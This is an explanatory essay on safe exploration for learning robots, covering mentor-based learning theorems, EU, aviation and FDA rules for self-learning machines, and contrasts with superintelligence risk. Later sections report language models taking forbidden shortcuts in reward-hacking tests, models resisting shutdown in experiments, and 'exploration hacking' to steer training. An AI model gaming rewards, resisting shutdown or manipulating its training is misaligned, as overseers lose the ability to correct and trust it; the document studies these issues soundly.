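A learner that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has only a 37 percent chance of staying safe for 1,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the learner's total risk beyond the mentor's, and not just the average per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

The paper's first theorem shows that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. The learner can't use an answer from one region to work out the correct action in another, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and these risks accumulate until a catastrophe is almost certain.

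The second theorem shows that the learner can succeed if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Advice must also carry over between similar situations. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Using the mentor's advice from a nearby situation adds little risk. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and acts on the prediction only if the mentor has chosen that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions. Under these assumptions, both the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help approach zero.

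*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that must also earn reward, in a world where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the machine. SOOPER and SBSRL leave this setting open. On average, the learner comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

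The learner could still need to ask an impractical number of questions. Ignoring constants, the 2025 paper's upper bound on the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of quantities that describe a situation. With one quantity and a million rounds, the bound is about 3 percent. With the 14 joint angles and speeds of a seven-jointed arm, it is 63 percent for the same number of rounds, and reaching 10 percent would take $10^{30}$ rounds. A real learner might ask far less often than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

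The guarantee also depends on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system. Like a slope limit, the assumption about similar situations is doubtful near contact, where risk can change abruptly. The 2025 paper answers a comparable objection, about spots of nearly equal size on an X-ray, by arguing that a good description would not treat the two cases as similar. The learner then has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, which Plaut and colleagues call "far from trivial". For example, a table may look familiar even though a hand is hidden behind a box.

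Still, for safety, unfamiliarity is a better reason to call a person than stalled progress. A robot that moves smoothly into a place it has never seen would not trigger UniIntervene, but it would ask for help under a rule based on unfamiliarity.

The theory also assumes that the mentor answers before the learner acts. A robot arm above a table can usually stop and wait, but a humanoid in mid-step would need a fallback policy to keep it upright until the answer arrives.

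## What do safety rules allow a machine to learn after it is installed?

European machinery law will let an installed machine keep learning its job, as long as the learning can't create a hazard for people. Aviation regulators are stricter and have so far focused on models that stop learning before approval. The US medical device regulator can approve a range of later changes in advance.

### Why learning undermines an approval

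An approval is based on evidence about one version of a machine. Showing that the machine makes dangerous mistakes in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 attempts without a mistake. At 25 seconds each, that is 21 hours of nonstop testing. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 2.4 years. If the policy changes every night, the evidence will be out of date before the test ends.

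Evidence about the old version is still somewhat relevant after a small update, but it is hard to know how relevant. For example, the Pong learner that Saunders and colleagues tested still behaved erratically around catastrophic actions after it had mastered the game.

Let $R(\pi)$ be the rate at which people get hurt when the machine runs policy $\pi$, and let $r$ be the highest rate a regulator will accept. A developer can then try to show one of the following:

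- Frozen policy: $R(\pi_0)\le r$ for the tested policy $\pi_0$, and the machine never runs another.
- Range approved in advance: $R(\pi)\le r$ for every policy $\pi$ in a described set.
- Independent protection: $R(F(\pi))\le r$ for any policy at all, where $F$ is a protective function outside the learner that limits or stops the machine.

A fence with a gate that cuts the power when opened is an example of independent protection. A safety filter is another example, if its designers can show that it works whatever action the policy outputs.

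### Machinery in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers factory robots among many other machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, and until then a directive from 2006 remains in force. It excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, which may exempt some custom-built learning robots. A company that builds a robot cell for its own factory isn't exempt, because it legally counts as a manufacturer.

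The law has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy, though its list of definitions doesn't explain the phrase. The main conditions are these:

- Before sale, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is intended to evolve.
- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
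- Neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this applies during the "learning phase" too.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

These conditions permit learning but make it hard to rely on the learning system to avoid dangerous actions. The manufacturer has to show that no exploratory action within the movement space could hurt someone. The easiest way to show this is usually to keep people out of that space.

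The law also limits how far a manufacturer can rely on a human supervisor. Designers have to reduce operators' fatigue and stress, in part by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". An emergency stop may only back up other safeguards. The main safeguard therefore can't be a person who watches a robot practise for eight hours with a hand near the stop button.

Self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function must undergo outside assessment, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law. They account for two of the six categories of product for which such assessment is compulsory. The requirement applies whether the manufacturer sells the system separately or builds it into a machine, but for a built-in system it covers only that system, not the whole machine.

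| Part of a robot cell | Who has to assess it |
|---|---|
| A policy that keeps learning to place parts, with separate protection for people | The manufacturer, unless another rule requires an outside body |
| An ordinary laser scanner that stops the arm when someone approaches | The manufacturer if it fully follows recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| A camera system that stops the arm and keeps learning to recognise people | An outside body |
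| The same camera system, frozen after training | Unclear, because the law doesn't define "self-evolving" |

The last row matters commercially. A frozen network no longer evolves, so under the ordinary meaning of the word, it falls outside the category. An assessor could argue that it still belongs because machine learning produced its behaviour and the same doubts about testing apply.

A later change can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". This is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety controls. A nightly policy update that the manufacturer planned doesn't qualify. If a factory adds learning that the manufacturer didn't foresee, the update may qualify. If it does, the factory takes on the manufacturer's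 legal duties.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires its developer to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Article 43 exempts changes to such a system from a new assessment if the developer determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

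Machinery was going to come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended most of this overlap when it entered into force on 27 July. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

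The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements have to reflect. The list includes Article 15, which has a rule on feedback loops, but not Article 43, which exempts changes determined in advance. Makers of learning machines will therefore probably depend on the Machinery Regulation's own exception for changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. That exception is broad, but it doesn't specify how precisely a manufacturer should describe the planned learning.

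The Omnibus also narrows what the AI Act counts as a safety function. An AI system that only improves performance or automates a task doesn't perform a safety function, even inside a regulated product. But a safety component still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A policy that controls a heavy arm could meet that definition if nothing else would stop the arm, so independent protection may simplify the legal position as well as the engineering.

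From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, manufacturers will have to rely mainly on the Machinery Regulation's general wording. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation that follows occupational risks, notes that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under that law. Once standards for the AI Act exist, manufacturers may use those in the meantime.

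### Industrial robots: limits on movement

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets the same limits on a robot's movement whether a programmer specified it or a neural network generated it. The standard appears to contain no separate procedure for approving a policy that changes itself. Its 2025 revision has separate parts for the robot and the complete installation, and incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people.

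When a person is inside the fence guiding the robot by hand control at reduced speed, the tool may move at no more than 250 mm/s. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 2 m/s², it would travel about 14 cm from that speed before stopping.

In automatic operation, a robot can instead keep its distance from people. Leaving out allowances for measurement error, the 2016 specification calculates the distance at which the robot has to start stopping as

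$$S=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+d_s.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, normally taken as 1.6 m/s, and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. The safety system takes time $t_r$ to react, and the robot then takes time $t_s$ and distance $d_s$ to stop.

Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s². At 1 m/s the arm stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 m, so the required distance is 1.1 m. If the arm learns to move at 2 m/s because that earns more reward, the required distance rises to 2.4 m, and a scanner set for 1.1 m reacts too late. The protection is independent of the policy only if a separate controller caps the speed or the scanner's distance changes with the speed.

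Some robots may touch people if the contact stays below limits for force and pressure. For a hand trapped against a surface, the 2016 specification limits force to 140 newtons and pressure to about 200 to 300 newtons per square centimetre. A controller can enforce the force limit whatever the policy does, but the learner can still make contact dangerous by concentrating the force on a small area. If the arm learns to carry a part with a thin edge facing outwards, 140 newtons on an edge of 0.2 square centimetres gives a pressure of 700 newtons per square centimetre, more than twice the limit.

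### Aircraft: frozen models first

Aviation regulators treat how a model is trained and whether it keeps training in service as separate questions. In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its first detailed guidance on machine learning to models "frozen" at the time of approval. The guidance excluded adaptive and online learning, in which a model continues to change in service.

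EASA kept that limit in the second issue of the guidance, published in March 2024, and also excluded reinforcement learning. The guidance therefore did not cover a flight controller trained by trial and error in a simulator, even if the controller could no longer change after training.

Even frozen models may be barred from the most critical uses. Aviation engineers assign each component a level from A to E according to how serious its failure could be. EASA said that it would at first accept no models trained on labelled examples at levels A or B, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous event. It would accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D, where the consequences are minor. It cited a lack of experience and of mature ways to show compliance.

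In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Its announcement does not list learning in service among the additions. EASA also proposed formal rules in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover learning from labelled and unlabelled data, with reinforcement learning to follow later. The agency had not yet responded to the public comments as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

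The US Federal Aviation Administration makes a similar distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). It calls a system that finished training before use "learned AI" and one that keeps learning in service "learning AI", and treats their safety assurance as separate problems. The agency plans to proceed in steps, gaining experience with lower-risk uses first.

### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

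The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device when it approves the device itself. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan. In its 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

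In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. A retrained version that passes the agreed tests can replace the old one. If the manufacturer found that the software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wanted to advertise this, the FDA would have to review the new use because it is outside the plan.

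The approach suits robots whose updates arrive in batches, because each version can pass a test before release. It fits exploration less well, because a robot that explores can do harm while gathering data, before there is a new version to test. The monitoring software, by contrast, learns from recorded data and doesn't experiment with unfamiliar alarms on patients.

### One robot cell that practises overnight

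Suppose a robot arm in a fenced cell at a European factory plugs connectors into circuit boards during the day. The factory's managers want it to practise from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., which allows 1,152 attempts of 25 seconds each.

Under a strict freeze, the arm would stay idle at night. The factory could still record the daytime attempts, retrain the policy in a simulator and install a tested version later. But connector insertion depends on contact, so a simulator may not model it accurately enough.

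With a range approved in advance, the manufacturer could state in its risk assessment that learned corrections may move the connector by at most 5 mm and add at most 20 newtons of force. The LEGO-sorting robot had a similar fixed limit on its corrections. The factory could then use the last two hours of the night to test the new policy. If the policy made no dangerous mistakes in 288 attempts, its rate of such mistakes would very probably be below about 1 percent. If the test revealed an obvious setback, the factory could return to the previous version. But the test is far too short to show that the policy is safe for someone standing next to the machine, and it doesn't cover the exploratory actions earlier in the night.

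Independent protection deals with those actions. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an interlocked gate must prevent the arm from starting while the gate is open and stop the arm when someone opens it. If the arm needs half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time. If the gate is less than 0.8 m from the danger, it must also stay locked until the arm has stopped. The learner must not be able to change the gate, the speed limit or the controller that enforces them.

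The gate makes unattended practice harder, because nobody can reach in to free a jammed connector. If the arm needed help as often as the one in the FIND experiment, people would have to enter this cell 40 times a night, stopping and deliberately restarting the arm each time. The factory would need a fixture that releases the connector automatically, or would have to accept that practice often ends early.

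The most practical arrangement combines all three approaches. The locked fence protects people at night, bounded corrections limit damage to the equipment, and the factory tests the policy each morning and then freezes it. During the day, people still need protection that doesn't depend on the new policy, because the test is too short to replace that protection.

The Machinery Regulation mainly protects people, so a factory has considerable freedom to risk damaging its own gripper while the arm learns overnight with nobody inside the fence. In this case, a safety budget or a fallback policy mostly saves money. But a gripper that cracks at 3 a.m. may drop a part when a worker is nearby at 9 a.m., so the factory should inspect the arm before the day shift as well as test the policy.

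### Does freezing make machines less safe?

Developers can object that a frozen machine keeps making mistakes it could have learned to avoid. Regulators accept part of this. The FDA's 2019 paper calls learning from real-world use one of the greatest benefits of machine learning in medical software. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't.

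EASA says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It asks for evidence proportionate to the risk, control over which version is in use, and monitoring after release for any drop in performance. So a developer who believes an update makes a machine safer must show that it does before the update replaces a version already supported by evidence.

Delaying an update can also lead to injuries. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet of robots injures two people a year and a good update would halve that. Holding the update back for three months of testing would lead to an average of 0.25 extra injuries. Suppose also that a bad update would raise the rate to 20 a year and take a month to detect, so releasing it immediately would lead to an average of 1.5 extra injuries. If testing catches every bad update, waiting is safer only if more than one update in seven is bad.

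Developers rarely know that proportion for a new learning system and need tests to estimate it, so there is good reason to start with a freeze. The case for keeping the same delay is weaker once a system has a long record of good updates. A change control plan can shorten the delay without dropping the tests.

Some machines must adapt before anyone can test the change. In simulations of the X-15 by Dydek and colleagues, a modern adaptive controller could cope with a fault only by adjusting during the flight. Regulators would have to approve the rule such a machine uses to adapt, including how far and how fast it may change the controls.

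## How does unsafe exploration differ from the dangers of superintelligence?

An exploring robot does harm because it doesn't yet know what its actions will do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The danger researchers most often associate with it is that it would know very well what its actions will do and use that knowledge to pursue the wrong goal. Knowing more about the effects of actions reduces the harm from exploration, but it can make an AI with the wrong goal more dangerous.

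Amodei and colleagues used the word "accident" for both unsafe exploration and the dangers of superintelligence, meaning unintended harm from a badly designed machine learning system. They noted in 2016 that public debate about accidents had mostly concerned extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a misspecified objective. In their view, people can discuss accidents productively without invoking such scenarios, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They called small accidents a very concrete threat and larger ones harder to gauge, but they still wanted an approach to safety that would stay relevant as systems became more powerful.

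### Ignorance and wrong goals

Let $R$ be the reward that designers wrote down and $R^*$ the reward that would express what they wanted. A learner acts on an estimate $\hat Q_R$ of future reward. The error in that estimate, judged by what the designers wanted, has two parts:

$$\hat Q_R-Q_{R^*}=(\hat Q_R-Q_R)+(Q_R-Q_{R^*}).$$

Unsafe exploration comes from ignorance, which shrinks with experience, whereas the danger at issue with superintelligence is a wrong goal, which no amount of experience with the reward function $R$ will correct. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. The robot might switch off its own camera, and learning more about cameras would make it more likely to do so.

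*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid puzzles, separates the two similarly. In some puzzles, the visible reward matches what the designers want, and the difficulty is acting safely. In others, the visible reward differs from a hidden score that records what the designers want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the puzzles into text and gave them to four language models without explaining the goals. The table shows average results for one of the models, GPT-5-mini.

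| Puzzle | Hazard or temptation | Visible reward | Intended score | Best intended score (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | Walking into water | 46.0 | 46.0 | 45 |
| Distributional Shift | Lava in a new place | −34.1 | −34.1 | 40 |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden short cut | 28.1 | 13.4 | 40 |
| Tomato Watering | Making dry tomatoes look watered | 13.3 | 3.4 | 15 |
| Boat Race | Stepping on and off one arrow for reward | 9.4 | 12.7 | 45 |

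All four models nearly solved Island Navigation, the puzzle that tests safe exploration. A model can learn from text that water is dangerous, so it doesn't have to enter the water to find out. But the same models took the forbidden short cut whether or not a supervisor was present.

The division isn't always clear, though. The models failed badly when the lava moved, and GPT-5-mini failed there because it misjudged its own position, which is a failure of competence. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed the laps properly without being told to. Telling a weaker Qwen model to complete laps raised its intended score from −9 to 22, so it had failed partly because it didn't know the goal.

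Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on some of the puzzles by reinforcement learning. The visible reward rose, but the intended score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before trying the safer one. The harm in these puzzles therefore came from too little exploration, whereas on a robot arm exploration itself is the hazard.

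### Foresight, reach, second chances and resistance

An engineer often can't predict which command will snap a gripper, but knows that a snapped gripper is bad and can measure the force that precedes it. That is enough to define a cost function or build a filter. The worry with superintelligence is that a dangerous step would look harmless to everyone who could stop it. For example, if a system were far better at purchasing than a company's managers, it could sign a hundred ordinary contracts whose combined effect nobody had foreseen. Robots can also surprise engineers, as when the tendons on the humanoid neck frayed, but those engineers recognised the damage and stopped.

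Harm from an exploring robot arm stays mostly within its reach, about 0.85 m for a Franka arm. Robots that share a policy can all repeat the same mistake, but each still harms only what is near it. Software that acts through computer networks has no such limit. How far harm can spread depends on what people connect a system to as well as on how intelligent it is. Amodei and colleagues mention a button that cuts the power to a million houses. A simple learner with access to that button could do more damage in one random trial than a highly intelligent one confined to a table.

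Most failures in robot learning leave time to correct them. A team that breaks ten grippers can estimate the breakage rate and lower it. Even after a death, people can ground the fleet and investigate, as they did after the crashes in Tempe and Florida. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, would leave nobody able to use the result to adjust a safety budget. Nearly all the evidence on robots relies on counting failures, and that method cannot be used to test for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

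Resistance to correction is the most disputed difference. A robot arm learning to insert a plug usually has no information about its emergency stop, but a simple learner can come to avoid interruption without understanding it. Suppose a mobile robot can earn a reward of 10 by a short route or 8 by a long one, and operators halt half its trips on the short route, so those trips earn nothing. Algorithms such as Sarsa learn from what actually happens, including the interruptions, so they estimate the short route's value at 5 and switch to the long one, where nobody stops the robot. Q-learning estimates what the best actions would earn without interruptions, so its estimate for the short route stays at 10. *AI Safety Gridworlds* therefore classes Q-learning as safely interruptible and Sarsa as unsafe unless designers modify it.

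Even Q-learning is safely interruptible only under certain conditions on exploration. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the learner should obey interruptions more reliably over time, but that operators can't interrupt it all the time if it is to find the best policy. On hardware, these two demands compete, because an operator who stops every doubtful trial also removes data the learner needs.

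For more capable systems, the usual argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this argument incomplete because a system might have several goals, including some that a catastrophe would defeat, such as a concern for human welfare. Thorstad is right that the conclusion needs an assumption about the system's goals. But a system that reliably cared about human welfare would not pose this danger in the first place, so the possibility of such a system offers limited reassurance.

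Experiments don't settle the matter either. Thorstad reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told 13 language models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models kept working through the problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2 percent. DeepMind researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

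Thorstad concludes that the resistance came largely from unclear instructions and from one model. This is a fair reading of the experiment, which had nothing important at stake and did not include later models. A model can also appear compliant because it misunderstands the task. In Çağatan and Zhao's tests, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the interruption puzzle because it mistook the square that would shut it down for an object to collect.

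### The exchange after Safety Gym

After OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah argued online about what safe exploration means, and Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, joined in. They disagreed partly about words, but the argument also showed how much safe exploration in robots depends on an engineer who understands the danger better than the learner does.

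Hubinger's initial concern was learned exploration, in which a single network decides both how to do the task and how to explore. Engineers can't examine this exploration separately, as they can when exploration is random noise added to a policy. If the policy is safe without the noise, making the noise safe is an engineering task, such as clearing the area around the robot.

Shah replied that this mixed up two kinds of exploration. Exploration within an episode helps with the present attempt, so ordinary training for reward can teach it. For example, a robot might nudge a bag to find out how heavy it is before lifting it. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and would check how much health a monster had in the current match. Exploration across episodes gives up some reward in the present attempt to improve later ones, as when added noise makes the robot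 try an odd grasp that will probably drop the bag. Training that rewards each episode separately doesn't teach a policy to do this, so designers add it through a method such as epsilon-greedy or an entropy bonus.

Hubinger accepted the distinction and built a definition on it. Safe exploration research, on this account, tries to make exploration across episodes less damaging to the reward in the current one. Hubinger preferred this to the idea of avoiding accidental mistakes, because it is unclear from whose point of view a mistake is accidental:

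- For an engineer, any unintended failure is an accident, which takes in most of AI safety.
- For the training objective, an accident is anything that earns a low reward, which takes in every failure to generalise.
- For a system with goals of its own, an accident is an outcome that it didn't intend. Avoiding such outcomes is part of being good at pursuing goals.

Hubinger concluded from the last of these that avoiding accidental mistakes is a capability problem, which developers will work on anyway, and hardly a safety problem.

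Shah had argued only that machine learning researchers already used the term to mean avoiding accidents and that a second meaning would confuse them, not that this was the best definition. Shah also defended the usual meaning for current systems, because an engineer training a self-driving car knows what a collision is before the car has learned it and can use that knowledge to guide the training. Shah's examples were shielding and the human blockers in *Trial without Error*. Shah agreed with Hubinger that the definition wouldn't suit powerful systems, because it relies on an engineer who judges the whole system from outside.

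Ray doubted that the boundary between episodes would last, since people learn without one. Hubinger largely agreed, but thought it would still matter whether the training process itself rewards a particular act of exploration. Ray also saw no sharp line between accidents and other undesirable results. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but its owners also want to avoid movements that wear out its joints. Ray cited a joke that current methods learn not to hit a wall by hitting it millions of times. For now, faster learning and safer learning go together, but Ray expected that developers might eventually have to choose between learning about safety quickly and learning other things quickly.

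Evidence from robots gives some support to Hubinger's claim about capability, since pretrained policies make fewer clumsy mistakes than untrained ones. The language models in Island Navigation also made almost none. But the claim is a poor guide to the safety of people working near robot arms today, who can be hurt before the robots become more capable. It also depends on what the reward measures. A more capable version of FIND, the system that practised with a drawer and a mug, would still have no incentive to avoid scraping the drawer, because its reward did not penalise damage.

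Hubinger noticed a related difficulty with the safety budget. A cost limit expresses what the designers want, so setting one is partly a way of specifying the goal, which is a separate problem from the learner's ignorance. Much of the research called safe exploration therefore addresses both terms of the equation above. A designer who leaves a hazard out of the cost function has made the same kind of error as one who writes the wrong reward.

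### Exploring for skill without correcting the goal

Hubinger's deeper worry was that exploration can improve a system's skill without correcting a wrong goal. Suppose developers train a system to reach the end of a maze, and a green arrow always marks the end. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, exploration will help it find the arrow sooner. But visiting both the arrow and the end to find out which one the developers meant would not help it achieve the goal it has learned.

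Shah answered that a system with the right kind of uncertainty about its goal would investigate the goal for the same reason it investigates the maze, because the information is valuable to it. Hubinger agreed in principle but thought nobody knew how to produce such a system, how to verify that they had one, or which goals it should consider possible.

Robot learning has a small-scale example of this. An operator who takes over from BEE's policy supplies information about what people want that the arm would not get by trying more ways to insert a charger. The arm gets this information because a person who knows better is watching, since its exploration isn't directed at finding it.

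### Must an optimal explorer destroy itself?

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue that safe exploration will remain a problem as AI improves, and they support this with a theorem. If the problem were only a lack of capability, it ought to fade.

They consider an agent that is good at learning in a very general sense. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

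$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This asks less than it may seem to. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal once it does as well as anything can at the bottom of a pit.

The theorem rests on these conditions:

- The agent must become optimal in every computable environment, so its designers can't rule out any of them in advance.
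- Nothing resets the environment.
- The real environment offers no way to collect almost the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption.

Under these conditions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. One such event is the agent's own destruction. An agent that can no longer destroy itself has usually lost much of its power to act, just as taking away a driver's car prevents crashes by preventing driving. The agent therefore ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

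The proof uses a hypothetical hidden reward. Suppose the agent pulls a lever ten times and then never again. In some possible environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, an eleventh pull would bring maximum reward forever. The agent would never find that reward, so it wouldn't be optimal there. To be optimal in every possible environment, it must keep trying everything. If some manoeuvre has at least a fixed, nonzero chance of destroying the agent each time, repeating it forever destroys the agent with probability 1.

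Cohen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is fundamental, unlike crashes by self-driving cars, which one could expect to disappear as AI advances. The theorem shows that no amount of intelligence makes this standard safe to pursue, but it doesn't show that an intelligent agent would pursue it.

They give an example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent starts with a 25 percent chance that the second action gives a reward immediately, so one try is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it estimates only a 1 in 103 chance that the second action will ever give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent then stops exploring, which is sensible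 given the odds, although it may be wrong and would never find out.

The robots in the studies described earlier don't need to be optimal in every computable environment. SafeOpt and SBSRL search only for the best policy they can reach safely, and their designers use physics to rule out most imaginable environments. The theorem is a good reason to accept that compromise.

The theorem also applies to events other than the agent's destruction, such as an injury to a person. A locked fence makes that injury inaccessible from the start, so the theorem holds without anyone being hurt. But an agent that tries everything will also try every way of getting past the fence.

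### Safeguards for a learner that knows more than its overseers

Most protection for learning robots depends on someone knowing the hazards in advance. The learner in Road Runner exploited a fatal move that its blocker failed to recognise. Greater capability would make this problem worse, because the learner would have more options that nobody had listed, and if a rule kept it from reward, it would search more effectively for cases the rule didn't cover.

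Physical limits that the policy can't change should carry over better to superintelligence, because they hold however intelligent the policy is. But a cap on an arm's force limits only what the system does with the arm, and a superintelligent system could also write software, send messages or persuade the technician to open the gate.

Fallback policies need a safe condition to return to. This can be hard to define even for a robot. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly doing nothing is far from passive if the robot is carrying a heavy box. SOOPER's fallback can steer a small car away from a tyre, but no fallback can recall information that a system has already sent. The decision to switch to the fallback also relies on a model of what will happen next. If the learner can predict more than that model, the check may pass actions whose consequences only the learner could have predicted.

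Some ways of using human judgement to make exploration safe carry over to superintelligence better than others. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. It hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that it hands over control less and less often.

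They compare this with a mentor who vetoes dangerous actions. They think the veto is better if the mentor can recognise danger, because it interferes less. But a person may avoid a complicated and disastrous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and may not recognise the danger when a machine proposes it. In that case, exploring only as the mentor explores is safer.

This is the most promising of these ideas for a system that knows more than its overseers. But Mentee is an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment, and Cohen and colleagues could test only an approximation of it, in a simple simulated world. Mentee also still maximises whatever reward its designers gave it, and a mentor who makes its exploration safe doesn't correct mistakes in that reward.

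All these methods assume that the learner's trials are honest attempts at the task. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) find in *Exploration Hacking* that a sufficiently capable language model might instead alter its exploration to influence how training changes it. A robot arm that explores by adding noise to its commands cannot do this, so research on safe exploration has had no reason to defend against it.

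### Near-term, long-term and narrow

People often describe unsafe exploration as a near-term problem and the dangers of superintelligence as a long-term one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the division between the near-term and long-term camps a mistake. They argue that research, policies and collaborations that begin with today's systems can affect how later ones turn out, and that people who work on today's systems can use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who look further ahead.

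Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, adds that the two kinds of work compete little for money or talent, and that some problems, such as understanding what happens inside a network, matter for both. These arguments show that the communities should talk to each other, but not that a method for one problem will solve the other, and hazard lists mostly won't.

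The labels also combine four things that Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) separate in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Unsafe exploration on a robot involves current machines, immediate effects, fairly certain damage and mostly modest losses. The dangers of superintelligence involve much more advanced machines and effects that are less certain and far more extreme. Neither description specifies a date. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention a critic who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings with a survey suggesting that superhuman AI was not close, although Bostrom's argument did not assume it was.

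Some forecasters now think superintelligence is close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the latest forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI will develop. All of its forecasters expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected the first of these milestones soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

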